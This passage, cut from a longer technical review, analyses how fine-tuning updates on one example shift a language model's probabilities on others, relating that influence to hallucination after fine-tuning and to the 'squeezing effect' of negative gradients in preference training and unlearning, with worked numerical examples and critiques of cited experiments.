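| Change in logit | +0.985 | +0.485 | −0.010 |
| Change in log-probability | +0.980 | +0.480 | −0.015 |
| Probability later | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.0017 |
| Change in logit | +0.185 | +0.070 | −0.002 |
| Change in log-probability | +0.035 | −0.080 | −0.152 |

The similar token's probability rises from 0.01 to a little over 0.04, then falls to 0.03 by the later point. Its logit is still rising at that point, at a seventh of the initial rate, but a token gains log-probability only if its logit rises by more than the average rise across all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. At the start, the trained token has a weight of 1% in that average, and the average rise is only 0.005. At the later point, its weight is 80% and the average rise is 0.150, which is more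 than the rise in the similar token's logit.

The pull therefore weakens as the gap shrinks, while the downward effect of normalisation grows as the trained token becomes more probable. The other 98 tokens get no pull, so their probabilities fall from the start, like those of the shuffled words. The example produces both kinds of curve with a constant K, so a probability can rise and then fall even if the network's measure of similarity doesn't change.

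It also shows that the push can be strong only at the level of single tokens, where the trained token can come to have most of the probability. Ren and Sutherland derive the push from the fact that the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, but this constraint is extremely weak for complete answers. An answer with a log-probability of −90 has a probability of about 10⁻³⁹, so a rise to that level lowers the combined probability of all other answers by no more than that amount.

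### Checking that the pull comes from the trained answer

If many kinds of English text become more likely during fine-tuning, the model may only be getting better at the general style of the dataset. To test whether the trained answer has a more specific effect, Ren and Sutherland compared ChatGPT's rewrites of the preferred and rejected answers with the answer the model gave before fine-tuning. That original answer became less likely as the model moved away from its starting point. Rewrites of the preferred answer lost probability more slowly, while rewrites of the rejected answer lost it at about the same rate as the original answer.

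The baseline has a weakness because the model's original answer is a sample from the starting model. That model probably gave it an unusually high probability, which almost any change to the model is likely to lower. A slower fall for other answers is therefore not clear evidence of a pull. Ren and Sutherland's next test, which fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on the rejected answers instead, is more convincing. The probability of the rewrites of the rejected answers now fell slightly more slowly than the baseline, while that of the rewrites of the preferred answers fell at the same rate as the baseline. General practice with the dataset's style would not explain why the slower fall switched to rewrites of the answers used for training.

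They also repeated the measurements on test-set prompts, where the model had trained on neither the prompts nor the answers. They compared the training and test curves by eye and found that the curves differed most for the preferred answer itself, then for preferred answers to other prompts, then for the rewrites that kept the meaning, and least for the rewrites that kept the format.

This order conflicts with another of their suggestions, that format may affect the model more than meaning does during fine-tuning. They based it on the format-keeping rewrites usually having higher probabilities than the meaning-keeping ones. But a higher probability doesn't imply a larger change, because the format-keeping rewrites may have been more likely before training began. The comparison with test prompts measures differences between curves, and those were larger for the meaning-keeping rewrites.

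Ren and Sutherland asked ChatGPT to rewrite answers so that they kept their format but changed in meaning as much as possible. The rewrites do not separate the two cleanly. In the published example, the rejected answer offers more help if the user describes the situation, and so does the rewrite meant to differ in meaning. The experiments are therefore good evidence that learning an answer changes the probability of close rewrites of it, but weak evidence about which aspect of the rewrites matters.

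### Texts from the same writer

Similarity between gradients can differ sharply from similarity in meaning. Ren and Sutherland also fine-tuned models on other kinds of answer, including ChatGPT's rewrites, and measured how training on each kind affected the rest. Training on a rewrite affected other texts by ChatGPT more than it affected the original answer. By this measure, all of ChatGPT's texts were very similar to one another, however different their meanings. Ren and Sutherland suggest that a language model may have characteristic idioms and phrases that identify its writing, but they leave the question to future work.

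A shared author is only one possible cause. ChatGPT wrote its rewrites from a few fixed instructions, so those instructions may have made the texts similar in length, tone or sentence structure. Testing whether authorship matters would require rewrites by a second language model and by people, all following the same instructions. If training on ChatGPT's texts still influenced its other texts more than it influenced the texts by other writers, a shared author would be the more likely explanation.

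If the result holds more widely, a developer who fine-tunes on synthetic answers about cooking from one model might also raise the probability of that model's phrasing in answers about law. This effect would be hard to predict from the topics of the training data.

### Measuring similarity through its effects

Because of the cost, Ren and Sutherland never computed K for the language models. They used the formula to bound its size from below:

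‖change in log p‖² / (‖A‖² · ‖G‖²) ≤ η² · ‖K‖².

Everything on the left side of the bound can be calculated from the model's predictions. Ren and Sutherland tracked the bound during training, along with the average change in log-probability, which also shows the direction of the influence. Both measures were fairly stable for the different kinds of answer, and they take this as support for their assumption that relative influence stays roughly constant during fine-tuning.

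A stable lower bound is weak evidence that K is stable. The bound depends only on how K acts on the current prediction gap, so K could change greatly in other directions without changing the bound. The bound also comes from the same changes in log-probability that K is meant to explain, so it cannot independently confirm that two answers move together because their gradients are similar.

The measurements also conflict with part of Ren and Sutherland's explanation for why the probability of shuffled words falls steadily. They expect K between shuffled words and a trained answer to be very small, and they attribute the fall to downward pressure that nothing offsets. But in the formula, one answer affects another only through K, so if K were zero, the probability of the shuffled words would not change. The measured lower bound on K for shuffled text is large, especially late in fine-tuning,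 and the average change is negative.

A better reading is that the shuffled words are strongly linked to the trained answer, but in a way that lowers their probability. In the worked example, the 98 unrelated tokens also become less likely because they compete with the trained token at the same position. The norm of K measures only the size of the effect, so it can't be used to tell whether a probability rises or falls.

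### Extensions to single tokens and multimodal models

Ren writes in his thesis that the experimental support for the framework is limited to medium-sized datasets and models of roughly 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. He extends the framework to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that trains on a model's own answers, by using influence scores to group individual tokens.

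Analyzing individual tokens avoids some of the difficulties of analyzing whole answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* considers the first token, whose only context is the prompt, so the classifier's formula applies directly. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* also covers later tokens, in models that process images and text. It treats each token together with the text before it as a separate example, and derives the same three factors for the influence of one token on another.

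That paper also extends the assumption of stable influence to pretraining. It calls it a reasonable hypothesis that the relative influence between two examples during later training resembles their relative influence during pretraining. Ren and Sutherland measured influence only during fine-tuning, so their results cannot confirm this.

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) studies Pythia models at several points in pretraining, with a different measure of influence that also works for single tokens. It groups tokens into classes, such as opening and closing delimiters, and averages the influence between each pair of classes. Tokens of the same class strongly influenced each other, but the pattern of influence changed as the models learned new abilities, such as induction (continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text).

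Pretraining changes a model far more than a short fine-tuning run does, so this result is consistent with a stable ranking during fine-tuning. But it means that a similarity measured at one stage of pretraining may not predict influence well at another.

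## Whether cross-example influence explains hallucination after fine-tuning

A language model hallucinates when it presents something false as fact, or claims that a text contains something it doesn't. Ren and Sutherland hypothesize that supervised fine-tuning strengthens one kind of hallucination, in which the model answers question A with phrases or facts from the answer it was trained to give to question B. Other researchers have tested more directly what happens when a model learns new facts, and their results support some parts of the hypothesis better than others.

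### The borrowed-answer hypothesis

The evidence for the hypothesis is a curve from Ren and Sutherland's probing experiment. They took a training prompt A and measured the probability the model gave to a different training prompt B's preferred answer as a reply to A. The model never trained on this pairing, and B's answer generally makes no sense as a reply to A. Ren reports that its probability still rose throughout training, though more slowly than that of A's own answer. When the preferred answers to unseen test prompts were scored as replies to the same training prompts, their probability rose at first and then fell.

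Ren attributes the steady rise to two effects. Training on A's own answer raises the probability of similar answers to prompt A, including B's answer, which is similar in form and tone. Training on B's answer raises the probability of that text after prompt B, and part of this increase carries over to prompt A. In Ren's account, only the first effect applies to an unseen test answer.

This understates what happens to the test answer, because steps on all the other training pairs also change its probability through the shared parameters. The main difference is that the training set includes B's answer word for word. When the model trains on B, the answer it trains on and the answer whose probability is measured are the same text after different prompts, so their gradients are probably much more similar than those of two different answers.

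Ren expects the borrowing to be strongest when the two questions are about similar topics. He connects it to a type of error that Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, identified by searching pretraining data for the source of hallucinated facts. They distinguish three types:

- **Type A:** the correct fact was in the data, but the model still got it wrong.
- **Type B:** the data contained an incorrect fact, or a fact that loses its meaning outside its original context.
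- **Type C:** the data contained neither a correct nor an incorrect version of the fact.

Ren's hypothesis concerns Type B. In his example, a user asks for a Python function that uses the scikit-learn library to calculate the F1 score, a measure of a classifier's accuracy. The model's code imports a function called "fscore" from the library, but no such function exists, so the program fails. Ren suggests that the name might have appeared in tutorials or forum posts as harmless shorthand for the F1 score.

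Ravichander and colleagues found the names of many invented software packages of this kind in pretraining data. Of the models they traced, only OLMo's developers had disclosed its training data. OLMo invented 73 different package names, and 28 of them (38%) were in that data. Llama-3-70B's training data is undisclosed, so they searched C4, a large collection of web text, and found 21 of 29 names (72%). Some of the names they found belonged to modules in someone's own project, and others to functions in a different package.

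These figures show that the pretraining data often contained a possible source for the error, but not that the model drew on it. Some of the invented names, such as "my_class" and "container", would probably appear in any large collection of code. It would help to know how often equally plausible names that no model invented appear in the same data. The *HALoGEN* analysis also traces errors to pretraining, while Ren and Sutherland's curve comes from fine-tuning, so the analysis doesn't show that fine-tuning makes Type B errors more common.

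### From a rising curve to a false statement

Training on the specific text of B's answer seems to contribute to the curve, beyond what the model learns about the general style of the dataset's answers. The unseen test answers are a partial control for style, because they come from the same dataset and follow the same prompts. If the model had learned only style, their probability should have kept rising too.

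But the model may just be memorising that text. Teacher forcing supplies the first words of B's answer, and after several passes through the data, the model may be able to continue from those words whatever the prompt. The log-probability of the whole answer could then rise even if the model became less likely to start it after prompt A.

A better control would train two copies of the model on the same data, but leave B out for one of them. The difference between the copies would isolate the effect of training on B. Researchers could measure it separately for the opening and later tokens of B's answer, after a question similar to B's, an unrelated question and an empty prompt. If B's answer gained as much probability after the empty prompt as after the similar question, memorisation would be the better explanation. Ren's account predicts a larger gain after the similar question. The published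 curve can't distinguish the two explanations because it averages over 500 prompts without sorting the pairs by similarity.

The rise also doesn't mean that the model would ever write B's answer in reply to A. A's own answer gained faster, so the borrowed answer became less likely relative to the right one. If A's answer gained 40 units and B's gained 20, the odds of A's answer over B's would have grown by a factor of e²⁰, or about 500 million. The curve therefore gives no reason to expect more borrowed answers on the training prompts. The risk is greater on new prompts, where training has not directly raised the probability of the right answer.

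The probability of a complete answer is too strict a test, however, because the hypothesis also covers phrases. In the scikit-learn example, almost any sensible answer will import something from the library, and the error is in the name that comes next. A moderate change in one token's probability could cause that error. The most direct test would be to sample answers before and after fine-tuning and count the false claims that match a training answer to another question. Counting matches with held-out answers on similar topics would show how many occur by chance.

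### How a new text leaks into other prompts

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, ran a similar test on single words by teaching models one text at a time. They used a language model to generate 1,320 texts, each containing one of 12 keywords, with three keywords from each of four themes (colours, places, jobs and foods). The texts range from simple truths to falsehoods and randomly shuffled words. In one of them, vermilion is the colour that people most associate with joy.

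Sun and colleagues tested each text in a separate run. They inserted it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight examples, while the model continued ordinary fine-tuning or pretraining on the other examples. They gave the model the openings of unrelated sentences on the same theme, such as one about the colour of sand. For each opening, they divided the probability of the keyword after training by its probability before training. The priming score is the average of these ratios, so a score of 1 means no average change.

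After training on the vermilion text, a model completed a sentence about polluted water by writing that the water is often a muddy brown but can also be vermilion. The word still leaked into completions when the opening was about a different theme, such as jobs, but much more weakly. This pattern resembles local elasticity.

The ratio can be 1,000 even when the model would almost never write the word, as when the word's probability rises from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵. Sun and colleagues checked sampled text and found that the model did use a keyword more often when its probability was higher. Their experiment is therefore stronger evidence of borrowing than Ren and Sutherland's curve. The pattern was also clear after only three presentations of a text, spaced 20 batches apart, rather than dozens in a row.

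Of the eight measurements taken before training, the best predictor of the priming score was the probability the model gave the keyword in the text containing it. Texts caused priming when this probability was below about 0.001, and very little when it was higher. The relationship held in the PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama model families.

The prediction gap at a single step can't explain this threshold. For the keyword, the gap is one minus its probability, which is 0.999 at a probability of 0.001 and 0.99999 at 0.00001, so the initial push on the keyword's logit is almost the same in both cases. But a less likely keyword takes more steps to learn, so more influence can accumulate on other prompts.

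Suppose training raises each keyword's probability to 0.5 in its own text, and 30% of the rise in its logit carries over to another prompt where the keyword is rare. If all other logits stay the same:

| Keyword's probability before training | Rise in its logit in its own text | Factor by which its probability rises after the other prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| 0.00001 | 11.5 | 32 |

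The example reproduces the direction of the relationship but not the threshold, because the values in the last column rise smoothly. The example also implies that priming should increase as the model memorises the text. Sun and colleagues tested this over the first five gradient steps and found that the two increased together in PaLM-2 but not in Llama or Gemma. They conclude that the mechanism remains unknown.

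They found two ways to reduce priming. In the stepping-stone method, they rewrite a text so that intermediate descriptions lead up to the surprising keyword. A rewrite of the vermilion text might first describe a bright red with a hint of orange. On the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, this lowered the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM-2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama, while the models still learned the original text.

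Choosing the worst 48 texts probably exaggerates the improvement, since extreme scores tend to be less extreme when measured again. But simple rewrites and texts that spelled out the logical consequences of the new claim reduced priming less than stepping stones did. This supports Sun and colleagues' claim that how surprising the keyword is contributes to priming.

The other method discards the largest 8% of the parameter changes and keeps the rest. In PaLM-2, this lowered the priming score by a median of 96%, left memorisation largely intact and did not worsen next-word prediction on Wikipedia. The results were similar in Gemma and Llama. The one-step formula doesn't readily explain this, because the largest parameter changes in a plain gradient step also contribute most to learning the text. Memorisation may have survived because repeated training raised the keyword's probability in its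 own text so much that the model could lose part of the increase and still produce the keyword.

### New facts that damage old ones

Training on a new fact can also make a model fail a question it used to answer correctly. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona et al., 2024) varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts the pretrained model didn't know, then tested the models on closed-book questions, which they had to answer without looking anything up. The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than examples that agreed with their existing knowledge. As they eventually learned these facts, their tendency to hallucinate rose linearly.

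In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced this effect and examined its cause. They asked the model each question 20 times, with different examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model was always right and unknown if it was never right, and left out the rest. They then fine-tuned models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested them on known facts that were not in the training set.

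In the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% as the model learned the question format. It then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. Kaplan and colleagues also repeated the training with only some layers adjustable. Attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately and seem to store much of a model's factual knowledge. The final accuracies, in per cent, were:

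| Training | Unknown facts | Known facts in training | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, known and unknown facts | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| All layers, known facts only | not trained | 99.9 | 95.8 |

The damage appeared only when the model learned new facts. Fine-tuning on known facts alone did not cause it, and neither did training only the attention layers, which taught the model the format but almost none of the new facts.

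Kaplan and colleagues considered three possible explanations for hallucination after fine-tuning. The model might run out of capacity, so that new facts replace old ones. It might learn to answer whether or not it knows the answer. Or new facts might interfere with old facts about similar subjects, which is a form of cross-example influence.

To distinguish between these explanations, they taught the model invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some places had city-like names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned every invented fact in both conditions. Accuracy on held-out facts fell 39 points from its peak with a million city-like names, but at most 4 points with random identifiers at any scale. A shortage of capacity should have caused damage in both conditions.

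They also built two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of a city-like name with tokens from an identifier. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar each kind was to real cities in the model's last layer. After training on 10,000 names of each kind, the model had forgotten more when the names were more similar:

| Invented places | Average cosine similarity to real cities | Fall in held-out accuracy, in points |
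|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| City-like names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| City-like names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| City-like names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

This is good evidence for interference because the experiment measured similarity before training and by a different method from the one used for forgetting. It therefore avoids circularly defining similar examples as those that influence one another.

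### The interference formula

Kaplan and colleagues explain the result with a simplified memory that links a vector for each subject to a vector for each answer. Suppose the model takes one step on a new fact with subject vector k and answer vector u_a. For an old fact with subject vector k′, the logit of any answer y changes by

η · [u_y · (u_a − ū)] · (k · k′),

where ū is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current probabilities for the new subject. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes the answer for Milan toward Greece if the vectors for Bergadena and Milan overlap.

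This is the one-step influence formula for a simple linear memory. The overlap k · k′ and the inner products between answer vectors together form K, and the difference between u_a and ū comes from the prediction gap. The matrix A does not appear because the expression gives changes in logits rather than log-probabilities.

Over many new facts, forgetting in this model depends on the accumulated overlap, which is the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with the old subject. The account correctly predicts that city-like names cause more forgetting than the same number of random identifiers. But if we use the measured similarities as the overlaps, it wrongly predicts that a million identifiers cause more forgetting than 10,000 city-like names. The identifiers have an average similarity of 0.45, so their accumulated overlap is at least 200,000. For the names it can't exceed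 10,000, because a cosine is never greater than 1. Yet the identifiers caused a fall of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names.

One possible reason is that the vectors share a large common component, which would raise the cosine between any two places even if the facts about them are unrelated. Removing the average vector before measuring similarity would test this. Kaplan and colleagues describe their account as qualitative and claim only that it predicts which conditions cause more forgetting, but here even the predicted order of the conditions depends on how one measures overlap.

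The formula also predicts which wrong answers the model is likely to give. If new facts pull old ones toward their own answers, errors about Milan should tend to name countries that the training data assigned to similar invented places. Accuracy alone can't confirm this, since any wrong country lowers it equally. Checking the wrong answers for this pattern would connect Kaplan and colleagues' experiment more directly to the borrowed answers that Ren and Sutherland describe.

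### Learning new facts with less damage

Kaplan and colleagues also found a way to teach new facts with much less forgetting. In self-distillation, they saved a copy of the model after one pass through the known facts, then continued training with a penalty for moving the output probabilities away from the copy's. Accuracy on held-out facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty applies only to the training examples, so it must protect the held-out facts through the shared parameters.

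Penalizing changes to the parameters themselves was much less effective. In the experiment with 10,000 city-like names, held-out accuracy still fell by about 10 points unless the penalty was strong enough to impair learning of the new facts. The size of the parameter change therefore seems to matter less than its effect on the model's outputs.

They repeated the comparison on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers that contains facts only incidentally. Held-out factual accuracy ended 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 1.7 points with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ended only 2.6 points below its level before training, because it first rose as the model learned to follow instructions. The effect therefore also appears in more realistic data, but it is much smaller.

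### Confident answers about unknown people

Forgetting cannot explain why a model hallucinates an answer it never knew. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (*How do language models learn facts?*, 2025) studied this case by training small language models from scratch on invented biographies. Each person has a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. No attribute can be inferred from the others, so a model can predict an attribute reliably only if it has stored that fact. They tested each model on new wordings to check that it had learned the fact and not just a particular sentence.

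Training had three phases. The model first learned how common each attribute value was overall. Its performance then plateaued at the best level possible without information about individuals, for a time almost proportional to the number of people. In the third phase, it began to learn facts about particular people and immediately became overconfident about people who were not in its training data.

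This kind of hallucination therefore doesn't require fine-tuning. It may still come from influence between examples, if learning that one person was born in Shanghai also raises the probability of Shanghai for an unknown person with a similar name. Researchers could test this by checking whether the model's guesses about unknown people match the attributes of known people whose names have similar representations in the model.

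Zucchet and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on new people quickly corrupted the existing memories in the feed-forward layers. This agrees with Kaplan and colleagues' result that training only those layers caused almost as much forgetting as training the whole model.

The habit of answering every question remains a strong alternative explanation for false answers about unknown subjects. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which fine-tuned models answered unknown questions by imitating the responses to unknown examples in their fine-tuning data. This is also influence between examples, but it transfers a way of responding, not necessarily any particular fact.

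Kaplan and colleagues' experiment doesn't rule out this habit. They held the amount of training on unknown facts constant and found that forgetting depended on the names, which is strong evidence that the habit isn't the main cause of forgetting. But they measured accuracy on questions the model had answered correctly before. To test for the habit, someone would also have to ask about places the model has no information about, and count how often it gives a made-up answer instead of "I don't know".

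### Which hallucinations the mechanisms cover

The evidence that cross-example influence causes hallucination is strongest for two forms. In one, a word from a new text turns up in similar contexts. In the other, learning a new fact damages the model's knowledge of similar subjects. For both, researchers compared the model before and after training and changed the training data to see what made a difference. The same influence could plausibly explain Ren and Sutherland's borrowed answers in longer replies, but their curve doesn't show that fine-tuned models produce such answers more often.

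Some Type A errors may also come from interference. Ravichander and colleagues examined false claims about which universities US senators had attended, and found that the correct information was often in the pretraining data. Facts about other senators could have interfered with it, or the model may have seen it too rarely to learn it. They didn't compare models before and after fine-tuning, so we can't separate these causes using their data.

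Models can invent meetings between historical figures who were never alive at the same time. Borrowing a specific fact is a less likely explanation for these hallucinations, because Ravichander and colleagues searched the pretraining data and rarely found both names in the same document. The prompts asked about a "famous meeting" as if it had happened, so a simpler explanation is that the model tends to accept the user's premise.

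The borrowed-answer hypothesis applies even less to errors in summaries, because the text given to the model contains the relevant facts. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 hallucinated statements from the better-performing models and found that 83% came from misreading the supplied text, for example by confusing who did what, while the other 17% added information from elsewhere. Fine-tuning might still change how well a model reads, but the experiments on borrowed phrases and forgotten facts don't measure this.

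## The squeezing effect of pushing an answer down

Preference training and machine unlearning, which tries to make a model forget something, both push some answers down. The simplest way to do this is with a negative gradient, an ordinary training step on the answer with the sign reversed, so that its loss rises.

Ren and Sutherland found that when a gradient step pushes down an answer that is already unlikely, it tends to take probability from nearly every output and give it to the most likely one. They call this the squeezing effect.

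### How the logits move

Ren and Sutherland analyse the effect in a single softmax. A network turns the prompt into a feature vector h, and a read-out matrix W turns h into logits, z = W·h. They freeze the features and train only W. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to W is then (p − e_y)·hᵀ, where p − e_y is the prediction gap (predicted probabilities minus the target).

An ordinary step subtracts η times this gradient from W, and a negative gradient adds it. Multiplying the new W by h gives the new logits:

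z_new = z + s · (p − e_y), where s = η · ‖h‖².

If y is the penalised output, the one we push down, then

change in the logit of y = −s · (1 − p_y)

change in the logit of any other output i = +s · pᵢ.

The logit of the penalised output y falls, and every other logit rises in proportion to its own probability. The others rise because the softmax divides by a total over all outputs, so raising any of them increases that total and lowers the probability of y. Ren points out that raising the largest logit increases the total fastest, so the most likely output gets the largest rise.

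### An example with four outputs

Suppose a model can continue "My sister has a pet" with only four tokens, and we push down "puppy" with s = 1, a large step that makes the effect easy to see.

| | dog | cat | fish | puppy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Change in logit | +0.70 | +0.20 | +0.09 | −0.99 |
| Probability after | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |

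The probability of "puppy" falls by only 0.008, but that of "dog" rises by 0.10. More than 90% of that gain comes from "cat" and "fish", which the step did not target. Their logits rise, but the logit of "dog" rises more, so "cat" loses about 30% of its probability and "fish" about 38%.

### What is certain and what is a tendency

Ren and Sutherland prove two results for this model. The penalised output always becomes less likely, and the leading output, the most likely one apart from the penalised output, always becomes more likely. We can see why from the exact change in log-probability:

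change in log pᵢ = (change in logit i) − log Σⱼ pⱼ · exp(change in logit j).

The last term is the same for every output and lies between the smallest and largest logit changes. The penalised output has the smallest logit change, so its probability must fall, while the leading output has the largest, so its probability must rise. This holds for any step size and any starting distribution.

What happens to the remaining outputs depends on the distribution. Ren and Sutherland describe several trends: likely outputs tend to gain and unlikely ones to lose, and the squeeze is stronger when the distribution is more peaked or the penalised output is less likely. For a small step, one condition largely explains these trends. An output other than y gains probability only if

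pᵢ > Σⱼ pⱼ² − p_y.

In the example, the threshold on the right-hand side is 0.538 − 0.01 = 0.528, so only "dog" gains probability. If all V outputs are equally likely, the threshold is 1/V − 1/V = 0, so every output except the penalised one gains. The threshold is higher when the distribution is more peaked, because the sum of squares is larger, and when the penalised output is less likely, because less is subtracted. A larger step also raises it, to 0.563 in the example with s = 1.

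Ren and Sutherland checked the trends in a simulation with 50 classes, five features and a learning rate of 0.5:

| Starting distribution | Penalised class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly flat, about 0.02 per class | Class 42 | The lost probability spread evenly over the other classes |
| Peaked, with classes 5 to 11 relatively likely | Class 11, the most likely | Classes 6, 9 and 10 gained, and the rest hardly changed |
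| The same peaked distribution | Class 42, at about 0.00001 | Class 11 gained a lot, and all the others fell, including 6, 9 and 10 |

With 1,000 classes the squeeze was even clearer, though they note that a larger effective step size s may have caused this. They argue that the squeeze could matter in language models even at small learning rates, because vocabularies usually exceed 50,000 tokens. But the threshold depends on how concentrated the probabilities are, so adding thousands of tokens with almost no probability hardly changes it.

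For a fixed distribution, step size and leading output, penalising a likelier output always raises the leading output more, because it frees more probability. Ren and Sutherland expect the opposite trend. In the four-token example, "dog" gains 0.18 when the step pushes down "cat", but 0.10 when it pushes down the less likely "puppy". "Cat" supplies 82% of the gain in the first case, while "puppy" supplies only 8% in the second. "Fish" loses 32% of its probability in the first case and 38% in the second. An unlikely penalised output makes the squeeze worse in the sense that more of the leading output's gain comes from outputs that the step did not target.

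### Why the squeeze can continue

A push up fades as the prediction gap closes, but a push down gets stronger as the output becomes less likely. It lowers the penalised logit by s · (1 − p_y), which approaches the full step size s as p_y approaches zero. The loss also has no upper limit, so unlearning the output has no end point.

Repeating the push on "puppy" shows the result:

| Number of pushes | dog | cat | fish | puppy |
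|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.891 | 0.079 | 0.029 | 0.0004 |
| 3 | 0.949 | 0.038 | 0.013 | 0.00006 |

The probability of "puppy" could fall by at most 0.01, but after three pushes the probability of "dog" has risen by 0.25. Practical training methods can avoid this by weakening or stopping the push once the penalised answer is unlikely enough.

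### An equal push up cancels the squeeze

Preference training rarely pushes an answer down without pushing another one up. Suppose we push "cat" up as strongly as we push "puppy" down, after the same prompt. The push up changes the logits by −s · (p − e_cat). Adding the two changes gives

s · (p − e_puppy) − s · (p − e_cat) = s · (e_cat − e_puppy).

The probabilities p have cancelled. The logit of "cat" rises by s, that of "puppy" falls by s, and the others stay the same. With s = 1, the results are:

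| | dog | cat | fish | puppy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Push "puppy" down | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| Push "cat" up | 0.393 | 0.503 | 0.093 | 0.011 |
| Both at once | 0.523 | 0.407 | 0.067 | 0.003 |

With both pushes, "dog" loses probability instead of gaining it. At the start, "dog" is 7.8 times as likely as "fish". The push down alone raises this ratio to 14, but adding the push up keeps it at 7.8, which removes the squeeze completely.

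Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use this cancellation to object to Ren and Sutherland's account, in which the squeezing effect helps explain why preferred answers often become less likely during Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). They prove that with one prompt, one-token answers and frozen features, the preferred answer can't become less likely, because its logit rises while no other logit does. They conclude that the squeezing effect doesn't fully explain why preferred answers become less likely, and that an explanation must also consider how the features change.

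Ren and Sutherland accept that the pushes cancel when the contexts are identical. They maintain that the squeeze still dominates when the contexts are dissimilar, but leave a full analysis of the interaction to future work.

### Answers soon stop sharing a context

Ren develops this reply with a preferred answer that begins "I think" and a rejected one that begins "I don't believe". Once their wording diverges, the two answers have different contexts. He says that only the first token's contributions can cancel fully.

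The squeeze actually cancels for one more token. If each word is one token, both answers start with "I", so the two pushes at that position cancel. The next tokens, "think" and "don't", still share a context, the prompt followed by "I". Training raises the probability of one relative to the other, but the squeeze cancels, as it did for "cat" and "puppy". The contexts differ from the third token on, so most tokens in a long answer still have no exact counterpart.

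Different contexts do not remove the cancellation altogether. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the feature vectors of a preferred and a rejected context, and p⁺ and p⁻ are the predictions there, the combined change in the logits at the rejected context is

η · ‖h⁻‖² · (p⁻ − e_rejected) − η · (h⁺·h⁻) · (p⁺ − e_preferred).

The first part contains the squeeze. The second part offsets much of it if the features overlap strongly and the same tokens are likely in both contexts, but none of it if the features are perpendicular.

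Different contexts also allow one push to weaken while the other stays strong. Suppose the preferred token has a probability of 0.9 in its context and the rejected token has a probability of 0.01 in its own. The push up raises the preferred logit by only 0.1 times the effective step, while the push down lowers the rejected logit by 0.99 times the effective step. The push up is then too weak to offset much of the squeeze. In a shared context, the cancellation is exact regardless of how likely either token is.

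Ren offers another reason the squeeze may accumulate. A prompt about someone's favourite video game, for example, has many good completions. Pushing up each of them raises a different token, which tends to flatten the distribution, but pushing down many different tokens raises the same leading token each time, so those increases add up.

This contrast is correct for each kind of push alone, but it does not by itself prevent the cancellation. If a model takes ten pushes up and ten equal pushes down in one context at the same time, the ten copies of p from the pushes up cancel the ten from the pushes down, whichever tokens the pushes affect. The squeeze accumulates only if the pushes occur in different contexts or have unequal strengths.

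### The two-token experiment

Ren tested whether paired pushes cancel in a model that predicts each token from only the previous one. The vocabulary had 16 tokens, each with a random, frozen feature vector. He drew positive and negative sequences of equal length, with every token equally likely at every position. The model trained on both, with learning rates of equal size and opposite sign. He compared its 16 predicted distributions, one for each possible previous token, before and after training.

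Training on positive sequences alone made the distributions flatter, while training on both positive and negative sequences made them noticeably more peaked, although the most likely token could change during that training. Ren concludes that paired updates do not fully remove the squeezing effect and that it can accumulate over long sequences.

The experiment shows that balancing the pushes doesn't guarantee a balanced distribution, but it is much weaker evidence that the squeeze caused the peaks. The sequences pushed up and the sequences pushed down came from the same random process. Averaged over the possible draws, the pushes up therefore lower the leading logits exactly as much as the pushes down raise them, and the paired update is zero. Individual updates still move the logits at random, and enough random movement can make a distribution peaked.

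A control in which both pushes always share a context would separate these causes, because the squeeze would then cancel exactly. Each pair would raise the logit of one random token by s and lower that of another by s. With s = 1, a typical logit would drift by about 3.4 after 100 pairs in the same context, enough to change a token's odds by a factor of 30 relative to a token whose logit hasn't moved. The control would therefore produce peaked distributions even without any squeeze. Only an increase beyond the control's would be evidence of accumulated squeezing in the original experiment.

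Training on positive sequences alone produced flatter distributions because the training tokens were equally likely, which made a flat distribution the correct prediction. With the negative sequences added, training no longer pushed the model back toward a flat distribution.

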